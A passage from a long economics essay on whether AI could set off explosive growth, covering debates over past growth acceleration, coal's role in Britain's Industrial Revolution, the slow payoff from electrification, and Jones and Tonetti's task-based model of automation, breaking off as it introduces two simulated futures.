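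One commenter traced part of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Christiano to how they weight different periods of history. Christiano expects growth to accelerate once every so many doublings of the economy, whereas Garfinkel's regressions give every year the same weight. Counting doublings seems more sensible, because changes in growth come from what people do and far more people have been alive in recent centuries. But it also assumes much of what the case for smooth acceleration is supposed to prove, namely that growth speeds up sooner in a larger economy.

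Benjamin Jones doubts that past acceleration makes growth of 30 per cent a year plausible. Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, another tenfold rise was possible. Jones objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on the oldest and least reliable figure. If early growth was 0.03 per cent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was often zero, the rise was infinite. Growth rose by about 3 percentage points in every case, so Jones would conclude from history only that growth can rise by 3 points.

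Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, and does not rule out another tenfold rise. The other answers that history only shows growth can increase by about 0.3 percentage points. The first economist, who compared ratios, would have been right. Davidson still agreed to rely less on the argument. He also proposed using only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of the economy, so that nobody could get a huge ratio by choosing a period of almost no growth as the baseline.

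Davidson chose 1600 with hindsight. Someone in 1970 who expected another tenfold rise would have been wrong for more than fifty years. Hanson's figures allow a slightly fairer test because they contain two jumps, so we can use the first to predict the second. Growth rose by some number of percentage points in the move from foraging to farming. Adding the same number again gives a prediction for industrial growth of about 0.15 per cent a year, roughly 30 times too low. Multiplying the farming rate by the ratio of the first jump gives about 20 per cent, roughly four times too high. The ratio came closer, but this is a single test and nobody can check the figure for foraging.

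Jones also argues that growth of 30 per cent a year is hard to imagine. Income would double about every two and a half years, and after 25 years people would be about 1,000 times richer. He describes this as repeating all the progress in human history ten times over, since Americans are now about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. His comparison counts the gains in dollars. If we count doublings instead, the past 100-fold rise is between six and seven and a 1,000-fold rise is about ten, so those 25 years would contain about one and a half times as many doublings as all of history. Vox's *How AI could explode the economy* notes that no country has ever sustained growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, even when it could copy richer countries, as Japan did in the 1960s and China has in recent decades.

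### Britain's jump and its yearly swings

Britain has much better early records than the world as a whole. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, finds that British income per person grew by 0.13 per cent a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870, which covers the Industrial Revolution. Growth was almost four times as fast in the second period, so income per person a little more than doubled in both, even though the first lasted 614 years and the second 170.

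Comparing growth rates by ratio or by percentage points leaves out how much an economy's growth varies from year to year. Four times the early average is only about half a per cent, and a farming economy could grow that much in any year with a better harvest than the last. Four times a modern average of 2 per cent is 8 per cent, which rich countries seldom reach even in a single year.

To allow for this, we could measure the jump in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation is a common measure of how far growth in a typical year strays from the average. The calculation has two steps:

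size of the jump = rise in average growth / standard deviation of yearly growth in the old economy

comparable growth today = average growth today + size of the jump × standard deviation of yearly growth today

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the standard deviation of yearly growth was 4 percentage points in the old British economy and is 2 points today. The British rise of 0.35 points was then less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and a comparable jump today would add less than 0.2 points. The choice of yardstick makes a large difference if average growth today is 2 per cent:

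| How the British jump is measured | Comparable growth today | Time for income to double |
|---|---|---|
| As a ratio | About 7.4% a year | About 10 years |
| In percentage points | About 2.35% a year | About 30 years |
| In standard deviations of yearly growth | About 2.2% a year | About 32 years |

The standard deviation is a seriously flawed yardstick because much of the yearly variation in a farming economy came from the weather. If a bad harvest cuts income by 5 per cent and a normal harvest restores it the next year, growth is minus 5 per cent and then about plus 5.3 per cent, but the economy is no better at producing than it was before. Such recoveries could not have happened year after year, because each requires an earlier loss. Single years of fast growth therefore do not show that Britain could have sustained such a rate.

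Harvests affect average growth much less over long periods. If they can push income up to 10 per cent above or below its trend, they can distort growth in a single year by as much as 20 percentage points. The same swing distorts average annual growth by at most about 0.12 points over the 170 years from 1700 to 1870, and by about 0.03 points over the earlier 614 years. Britain's growth rate rose by 0.35 points between the two periods, more than twice those distortions combined, so the trend really changed, even though the rise was small compared with the yearly swings.

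The yardstick also shifts for reasons that have little to do with technological progress. Better grain storage would have smoothed out the bad years and made the later jump look larger. Booms in some countries also partly cancel out slumps in others, so world output varies less than the output of most countries, and the same method would predict a smaller jump for the world than for those countries.

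The yearly swings are still somewhat relevant. Some economic historians argue that long-run growth rose mainly because economies shrank less often and less severely, not because they grew faster in good years. Modern rich economies seldom shrink, so they have much less to gain this way. This is a better reason to doubt a repeat of the British jump than the size of the standard deviation. Yearly swings are a reason to be cautious about ratios, but they don't give a good estimate of what a second industrial revolution would do.

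The answer also depends on which years are compared. The later period in Broadberry's figures begins long before steam or cotton mattered much to the British economy, which lowers that period's average growth rate. Comparing the early British rate with the 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged for the past 150 years gives a 15-fold rise. The same increase today would mean growth of about 30 per cent a year instead of 7.

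Other economists see a much more abrupt change. Gregory Clark writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that economic efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to nearly 1 per cent a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800 in England. Efficiency is not the same as income, which also rises when people have more machines or work longer hours. Even so, the figures for England, the best-documented case, do not clearly show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a single jump.

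British incomes would be a poor test of Kremer's model even if everyone agreed on the estimates. In that model, population growth absorbs most of the gains in output until late in the acceleration, so income per person grows very slowly for centuries and then rises faster. Steady acceleration in total output would therefore produce this pattern in incomes, just as a single jump would.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

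Better population estimates for 5000 BCE to 1500 would help most in answering this question. If growth accelerated smoothly, it should be faster near the end of this period than near the beginning, once plagues and wars average out. If there were separate regimes, growth should stay at about the same rate after farming has spread. If there was a single transition, growth could fluctuate but should not rise steadily with population. The estimates would need realistic margins of error, because being off by a factor of 1.5 in a single year's figure is enough to change the answer.

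Archaeologists could also test the regional bursts of growth more strictly by first dating the start of intensive farming from tools, seeds and field systems, without looking at population, and then checking whether growth sped up at that point. In 2020, Garfinkel expected Alex Lintz's more rigorous analysis of the archaeological data, then in progress, to replace most of his own.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that the foraging era was one long regime in which the human capacity to make a living grew fairly smoothly, apart from rare disasters. Christiano accepts that smooth acceleration would be hard to defend if growth before farming was zero and not merely slow. Evidence of a long period without growth among foragers would therefore count against both of them.

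For later centuries, records from individual trades may be more useful than national totals. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the economic historian Anton Howes points out that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing around 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming. Steadily faster progress in trades such as weaving or metalworking before 1700 would suggest that the later take-off built up gradually, while sudden progress after 1700 would fit a single transition better.

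The same problem affects attempts to spot a new acceleration. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and had found no decisive evidence of a transformation as of July 2026. Some forecasts are specific enough to check within a few years. In October 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic said that one of the company's internal models projected that American output would be almost 50 per cent higher by 2030 under certain conditions, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). That would take growth of about 10 per cent a year for four years, which would soon show up in the national accounts.

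A change might be visible earlier in one part of the economy than in total growth. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. While the sector is 1 per cent of the economy, it adds at most about 1 percentage point a year to total growth, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary boom. At 10 per cent of the economy it adds about 5 points, and a year or two later about 10.

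## What set off fast growth in industrial Britain

Growth figures alone can't show whether Britain's take-off continued an older trend, but knowing its causes would help us judge whether AI could set off a similar one. Historians have credited science, secure property rights, overseas trade and coal, among other causes.

For centuries the economy depended on land, which nobody could make more of. If growth took off because coal replaced land, the Industrial Revolution would be an unusually close parallel to AI, because AI that replaced human workers would remove a similar limit today. If science was the cause, we should look mainly at how AI affects research. If the cause was better laws or wider trade, we can learn much less about AI from this period.

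### The limit set by land

Before industry, nearly everything people used came from the land. Fields grew food and flax, pastures fed sheep for wool, and woodland provided fuel. The horses and oxen that pulled ploughs and carts needed land too. Even iron depended on land, because ironmasters smelted it with charcoal made from wood. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) quotes the historian Tony Wrigley's estimate that making 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland.

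People could drain marshes and clear forests for farmland, but they soon ran out of good places to do it. A growing population therefore pushed wages down, as in Malthus's theory.

### Wages, plagues and rents

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used this link between population and wages to measure how productive England was from 1250 to 1870. Their wage data are the earnings of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. For population before 1540 they rely on records from villages and manors, and for later years on estimates by Wrigley and other historians. In its simplest form, their model is

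real wage = c × A / L^0.7

where L is the population, A is productivity and c is a constant that includes the fixed amount of land. If productivity stays the same, wages can rise only when the population falls.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the exponent of 0.7 from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed people for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. They estimate that the plague reduced the population by 32 per cent, which in the equation raises wages by about 31 per cent.

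Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so workers had become hardly any more productive in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which in this model can happen only if productivity is growing.

Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of this growth to about 1600, though the date is uncertain. The simplest version of their model gives a 60 per cent probability that it began before 1640 and 73 per cent that it began before 1680. They estimate that productivity did not grow before then, but they acknowledge that their data also allow the very slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply, about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. Their result therefore does not rule out a long, gradual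 acceleration.

They also measured one part of Kremer's loop, the effect of higher incomes on population, and found it weak. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses.

For the years after 1760, Bouscasse and colleagues could add figures for land rents and for the stock of buildings, machines and other capital. In their model, landowners receive a share of output equal to the elasticity of output to land. If that elasticity had stayed the same, rents would have grown as fast as output. But although population and capital grew very fast, rents rose only modestly. The importance of land must have fallen, and they estimate by how much:

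| | Elasticity to land | Elasticity to capital | Elasticity to labour | Output after capital and labour double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1760 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | About 1.38 times |
| 1860 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 | About 1.64 times |

The last column is calculated from the elasticities. Before 1760, doubling the number of people and the capital they worked with would have cut output per person by about 31 per cent. By 1860, the loss would have been 18 per cent.

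This change makes a great difference to how much of Britain's growth we attribute to higher productivity. England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million, and yet wages rose. If land had mattered as much as before, only very rapid productivity growth could have made up for such an increase in population. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated productivity growth in three ways:

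| What the calculation includes | Growth per decade, from 1600 to about 1800 | Growth per decade, from 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 4% | 19% |
| Land, labour and capital | 3% | 16% |
| Land, labour and capital, with land becoming less important | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last row. On that estimate, much of the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution came from the falling importance of land. Productivity grew by about half a per cent a year after 1810, roughly half the rate that Gregory Clark gives for successful economies after 1800.

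Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the distinction is partly a matter of labels. Using coal instead of wood is a technological improvement in the ordinary sense, and a simpler model would count it as productivity growth. Their estimate also indicates what kind of improvement it was.

Some assumptions behind these estimates are open to question. Builders' wages are used to measure what an additional worker could produce, although landlords and employers could sometimes force people to work for less. If people also worked more days each year, as some historians believe, estimated productivity growth rises to 3 per cent a decade before 1800 and 6 per cent after 1810, but the starting date of about 1600 hardly changes.

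A more important limitation for the comparison with AI is that the model holds the importance of land constant before 1760, because there were no capital figures to use for that period. If coal had already begun to replace firewood by then, the benefit would appear in the model as higher productivity.

### Coal as a substitute for land

Coal use had in fact grown enormously by 1760. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce Wrigley's estimates of the energy used in England and Wales, in petajoules a year:

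| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, people and firewood | 58 | 83 | 95 | 120 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |

The sources in the top row all needed land, and their output only about doubled in three centuries. Coal came from underground and used little land. According to Wrigley, replacing the coal that England mined in 1800 would have required 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country.

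Bouscasse and colleagues find that land became less important, and they cite steam power and coal as the main reason, but their equations do not include fuel. The idea that coal set off fast growth by replacing land is therefore an inference from their finding, and wages in the late eighteenth century give it some support.

Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 per cent. Under the old relation between population and wages, that would have cut wages by nearly a quarter if productivity had not grown. Instead, wages stagnated. Productivity growth of 2 per cent a decade would have offset only about half of the expected loss, so something else must have helped. The declining importance of land is a natural candidate.

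Replacing land, without any other gain in productivity, could explain much of the growth in total output but not a lasting rise in incomes. If land stopped mattering altogether, doubling the workers and the capital would double output, and each person would have as much as before.

In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, the long-run wage rises with productivity growth divided by the importance of land, so without productivity growth it stays where it was, however unimportant land becomes. In the version of the model in which people work more days, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade eventually raises wages about fourfold if land matters as much as it did before industry, and 19-fold if it matters as little as it did in 1860. By making land less important, coal therefore made other improvements far more valuable, but wages would not have risen in the long run without those improvements.

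We also cannot tell from low rents what replaced land. Coal could not provide food or fibre for cloth. Britain met part of this need with land overseas, including the American plantations where enslaved people grew cotton. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that these overseas supplies, along with coal, were an important reason Britain industrialized before China.

### Whether Britain needed its coal

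To test the importance of coal, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) compared population growth in European cities near coalfields with growth in other cities from 1300 to 1900. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterward.

People might have opened mines near cities that were already about to grow, which would make coal look more important than it was. To deal with this, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used each city's distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and formed hundreds of millions of years before anyone built a city. They also allowed for other possible influences, such as access to the sea, national borders and how well the land suited potatoes.

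In a 2014 working paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke calculated that coal explained about 60 per cent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900. This is good evidence that coal affected where people lived and worked, but weaker evidence that it raised growth overall, because a factory that opened beside a coalfield might otherwise have opened elsewhere. City size is also an imperfect guide to income.

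Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their argument starts from the rents that mine operators paid landowners for the right to dig. If the easily reached coal had been running out, its price would probably have risen, and owners of shallow seams would have demanded high rents to let anyone mine them immediately. In an earlier draft, Clark and Jacks calculated that rents would then have been about 42 per cent of the price of coal at the mine in the 1740s. Actual rents were only about 10 per cent.

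Clark and Jacks infer that England had plenty of coal it could mine at similar cost without a breakthrough in mining. Output grew because demand rose, and it could have grown earlier if demand had risen earlier. They conclude that owning coal reserves added very little to British incomes.

Clark and Jacks also estimated what it would have cost Britain to import timber from the Baltic if Europe had had no coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke report their estimate as no more than 4 per cent of national income, even in the 1860s. But this depends on how much timber the Baltic could supply. England and Wales burned about four times as much coal in 1850 as in 1800. At Wrigley's rate, replacing the coal burned in 1850 would have taken some 45 million acres of woodland, an area larger than England. Clark and Jacks accept that timber would have been running short by the 1860s, but argue that the textile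 industry was well under way before energy became a serious problem. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, a short review of the debate, describes their findings as "admittedly speculative".

The low price of coal does not settle the question either, because a cheap input can be very important if the next best alternative is scarce. We would need to know how quickly timber would have become expensive as Britain bought more, which was never tested because Britain had coal.

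Steam engines probably had little to do with the early part of this change. They supplied 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower in 1800, and still less than half in 1830. The Soft Machines blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal in 1800. Most of the rest heated homes, iron furnaces, breweries and brickworks. Coal could therefore have relieved the pressure on land in the eighteenth century, before steam power became widespread in the nineteenth.

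### Expensive workers and cheap fuel

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that inventors developed the new machines in Britain rather than elsewhere because British wages were high and coal was cheap, which made machines that used fuel to save labour unusually profitable. He calculates that energy in Beijing cost nearly twice as much as in London and twelve times as much as in Newcastle, which was close to the mines.

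Suppose a machine costs 10 pounds a year to own and run, and does the work of one person. It is worth buying where workers earn 15 pounds a year, but not where they earn 7. A mechanic in the low-wage country might think of the same machine but see no reason to spend years developing it. As engineers improved the designs and cut fuel use, the machines also became worth buying where wages were lower or coal cost more.

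Allen's theory also describes a feedback loop. Growth in the seventeenth century helped raise British wages, high wages made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines brought further growth. But the loop starts with growth that had already happened, so it cannot explain why productivity began to rise around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues think the theory helps explain how growth continued and why it took a direction that made land less important.

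They use their date to test other theories too. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast emphasize the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament shared power with the Crown and property became more secure. By then productivity had already been growing for most of a century, and the figures show no sharp acceleration afterwards. The new institutions may have helped sustain growth, but they came too late to start it. Printing and overseas trade fit the date better. London's population grew from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of expanding trade. But many things changed in those years, and we cannot tell from the date alone which of them mattered.

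### Science and craft in a loop

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks the crucial change was in how people produced and shared knowledge. He distinguishes "propositional" knowledge, which explains how nature works, from "prescriptive" knowledge, which is instructions for making or doing something. A bread recipe is prescriptive knowledge. Knowing why the dough rises is propositional knowledge, and it makes it much easier to work out what to change when the bread fails.

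Scientific and technical knowledge can each help to produce the other. In the mid-seventeenth century, experimenters showed that the atmosphere has weight and can push a piston. Newcomen's steam engine relied on that push, although historians disagree about how much of the science Newcomen knew. Steam engines later led the French engineer Sadi Carnot to ask, in 1824, how much work an ideal engine could get from a given amount of heat. The answers grew into thermodynamics, which engineers used to design better engines.

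Preserved food shows what happens when the feedback loop lacks one half, an understanding of why a technique works. In 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food by sealing it in jars and heating them. Nobody knew why it worked, so producers could improve it only by trial and error. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur showed that microbes make food spoil. This allowed researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1890s to work out how long to heat each kind of food and at what temperature.

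On Mokyr's account, many earlier societies had brilliant inventors, but progress faded because so few people understood why the inventions worked. In the eighteenth century, scientific societies, cheap books and a belief in useful knowledge helped scholars and craftsmen learn from each other. In the growth equation, this raises φ, because each discovery makes later ones easier to find.

Mokyr argues that coal was not essential. As Fernihough and O'Rourke report, he thinks that without it inventors would have worked on replacing it, perhaps with water power, peat or wood. In his view, scarcity influences what people invent but does not cause them to invent. He gives the example of Ireland, which did not industrialize as Britain did. Ireland had to import coal at two to two and a half times the British price. Outside metalworking, though, fuel was at most 4 per cent of costs, so expensive coal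 would have raised Irish costs by no more than 10 per cent, and lower wages should have more than made up for this.

This is a good argument against the idea that coal alone decided where industry grew. Critics of Mokyr's own theory point out that the early cotton machines owed little to science. Bouscasse and colleagues find that his explanation, a new culture of progress, fits their timing reasonably well, but add that it is unclear exactly when such a theory predicts growth should begin.

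Mokyr and Allen are partly answering different questions, so both could be right. A better way of finding improvements can explain why Britain kept making them, and high wages can explain why so many of them saved labour. Cheap coal then let the economy use them on a scale that woodland could not have supported. If this combination is correct, replacing a fixed input, woodland, with coal was a large part of the British take-off, but it depended on a flow of new ideas that had started well before.

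### How far labour resembles land

Labour now limits growth much as land once did, because investment cannot readily produce more of it. The comparison suggests that AI could affect incomes more than coal did. When coal loosened the limit set by land, the population grew along with output, so more people had to share it. If machines replaced labour, output could grow while the population stayed the same, and average income would rise.

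Replacing land with coal, however, was easier than replacing labour with machines. Coal replaced land mainly as a source of heat and power, and heat from coal can do most of what heat from wood can do. Labour has far more varied uses. People care for patients, repair pipes, teach children, negotiate contracts and decide what a company should make. A machine that can do one of these jobs may be no help with the others, and demand for some of the most personal work, such as health care, grows especially fast as people get richer.

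Britain became an industrial economy even though land lost only about half of its importance in a century. Partly replacing labour could therefore also speed up growth. But British income per person grew by only about half a per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, so this history cannot show that replacing a fixed input leads to explosive growth.

After 1760, rents rose modestly while the rest of the economy grew very fast, so landowners received a shrinking share of total income. If the same happened to workers, wages could stay roughly flat while output grew rapidly and most of the gains went to the owners of machines.

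The elasticity of output to land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the century after 1760. By contrast, the labour share has not fallen much in the 2020s, which is evidence that AI has not yet replaced labour on a large scale. But we can't infer much from this about the next few decades. The fall for land averaged only 2.5 percentage points a decade, and a decline in the labour share at that rate would be hard to notice within a few years.

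The labour share of the AI industry itself might give an earlier sign. For growth to escape the limit set by human labour, AI would have to make up a large part of the economy, and producing it would have to require very little labour. AI companies' own employees do only part of that work. Their suppliers also employ people to design and manufacture chips, build chipmaking machines, construct data centres and generate electricity.

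For example, an AI company might spend 20 of every 100 dollars it earns on wages and 60 on supplies, and keep 20 as profit. If half of the money it pays to suppliers ends up as wages somewhere along the chain, the total labour share is

20 + 60 × 0.5 = 50 per cent

even though the company's own payroll looks small. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the whole supply chain yet, though researchers could study each stage separately and add up the results.

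Such an estimate would need careful interpretation. If a chip shortage doubled chipmakers' profits, the labour share would fall even though the industry needed as many workers as before. Bouscasse and colleagues could infer that land had become less important because they had figures for rents, wages and capital over a whole century. For AI, the most useful evidence would be a labour share that kept falling for years, together with the number of working hours that go into each unit of computing, which higher profits do not change.

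## Why electricity and computers left growth near 2 per cent a year

Over the past 150 years, Americans have replaced steam engines with electric motors and horses with cars, and put a computer on almost every desk. Income per person grew at about 2 per cent a year throughout. Challenger's *Will Artificial Intelligence revolutionise the economy and financial markets?* quotes the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

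If none of these technologies raised the long-run growth rate, it is reasonable to ask why AI would. The answer depends on what held the earlier ones back. People may have needed decades to reorganise their work around each technology, which would have delayed the gains but not prevented them. Or the tasks that machines could not do may have limited the whole economy, so that better machines could help only so much for as long as those tasks remained.

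### Factories rebuilt around the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by looking back at electricity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as America's main source of mechanical power until about 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*.

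In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so little else changed. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

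Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributes about half of the increase to electrification. On this timetable, Solow's complaint in 1987 came too early. The microprocessor was then 16 years old, and factories still ran almost entirely on steam and water 16 years after the first power station opened.

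AI is spreading faster, measured by the number of users. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenues above 1 billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Survey figures in Clark Center's *AI and Growth* also show that most companies are still experimenting or running pilot projects, and only about a third have started to scale up.

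A company counts as an AI user even if it has only added AI to its old way of working, much as factory owners once attached an electric motor to the old shaft. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for this reason. The wait could be shorter than it was for electricity, because much office work can change without new buildings and AI may help companies redesign their work.

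Delay explains when the gains from electricity arrived, but not why growth stayed near 2 per cent. Over 150 years, the late gains from one technology should have overlapped with the early years of the next. Some gains did arrive in bursts, in the 1920s and with computers in the late 1990s, but neither burst raised growth permanently. One reason is that ideas became harder to find, so new technologies only partly made up for the fading of old ones, and weak links could be another.

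### Tasks that only people do

Charles Jones, the economist behind the research model, has worked with Christopher Tonetti to measure how much weak links matter. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats AI as the latest stage in centuries of automation. It divides production into tasks that are all essential. A farm, for example, has always had to till the soil, plant the seed and bring in the harvest, whether with oxen or a satellite-steered tractor.

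Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms therefore automate a task when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving while the person hardly does.

Substitution between tasks is much harder. A faster harvester can't make up for a field that nobody has planted. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input can make output unlimited, but if it is below 1, the scarce inputs keep output finite however plentiful that input becomes.

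Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily machines can replace workers across a whole economy are below 1, and one review puts the average at 0.3. The true elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines.

Spending on computers also gives some support to the idea that computing cannot easily replace the other things a business needs. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Businesses use vastly more computing than before, but its price has fallen faster than their use of it has grown. These figures come from data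 published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI hardware.

### Splitting up past growth

Jones and Tonetti use this model to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more capital do not account for. Its growth has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × gap

The baseline covers how much people improve at their tasks, plus any other gains that affect all tasks. The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

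Government figures for private businesses in the United States from 1950 to 2023 supply all the data needed except the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated that share by asking ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The estimated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. This means that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

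Automation also makes workers more productive, because it concentrates them on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is worth 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 per cent a year. The measure of worker productivity used in the model grew by 2.3 per cent a year, so concentration accounts for all of it and leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. The gap must therefore have been about 3.6 percentage points:

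−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 per cent a year

The government figures already remove the effect of education, so the baseline can be near zero even though workers have become much better educated. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing graduates in 1950 with graduates today at writing essays or solving equations without a computer. Today's graduates would probably not be much better.

These are minimum estimates of the gap. They rely on an assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Across all six sectors the minimum is above 3 points a year, but it depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, most of the gap disappears:

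| Sector | Minimum gap, percentage points a year | Minimum gap if automation was half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Farming | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Computers | 9.5 | 2.0 |

Machines have plausibly improved faster than people, but how much faster is far less certain. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic" and their results preliminary, and the numbers have changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk they gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation. An earlier abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses a slightly different measure and gives a gap of at least 5 points between machines and people.

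In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and nearly all income would have gone to people whose productivity barely changed.

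If this is right, computers and electric motors contributed a great deal to growth, even though the growth rate stayed the same. As each automated task became cheaper, it mattered less to total output, so machines had to keep taking over new tasks just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

### What free software would be worth

The same model gives a simple formula for how much a very powerful technology could add. Suppose that AI made one group of tasks free, with unlimited output, and left all other tasks as they were. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, total output Y depends on the output of each task as follows:

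1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + a₃/Y₃ + …

Here Y₁ is the output of the first task and a₁ is its importance, and so on. The equation works like the time a journey takes, which is the sum of the times for each stage. In a competitive economy, each task's share of the total on the right equals its share of income. Let s be the income share of the tasks that become free. Their output goes to infinity and their terms go to zero, which leaves (1 − s)/Y on the right. Output therefore becomes

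new output = Y / (1 − s)

If half of a journey is by train and the train becomes instantaneous, the whole journey takes half as long. No further improvement to the train can help. For other elasticities, written σ (sigma), output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), which gives smaller gains at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3:

| Share of income that becomes free | Output multiplied by, if σ is 0.5 | Output multiplied by, if σ is 0.3 |
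|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. In a related example from Jones, a computer can invert a matrix (a large table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

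The large gains come late because each remaining task becomes a bigger part of what holds output back. With an elasticity of one half, freeing the first 10 per cent of the economy raises output by 11 per cent. Going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles it, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten.

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all the work people now do on computers, which they take to be a third of the economy. Making all of it free would raise output by 50 per cent if the elasticity is one half, but by only about 18 per cent if it is 0.3.

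The formula leaves out an important benefit, which is that the people who used to do the free tasks could do other work. If all tasks needed only labour, and these workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s) a second time. Freeing half of the economy would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. Programmers can't all quickly become electricians or nurses, so the simple formula may be closer to the truth at first and too pessimistic later. Jones and Tonetti do let workers and machines move between tasks in their simulations of the future.

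### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This automation raises output, which pays for more research.

The slower of the two scenarios assumes that machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950. The faster one assumes that they improve as quickly as machines in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

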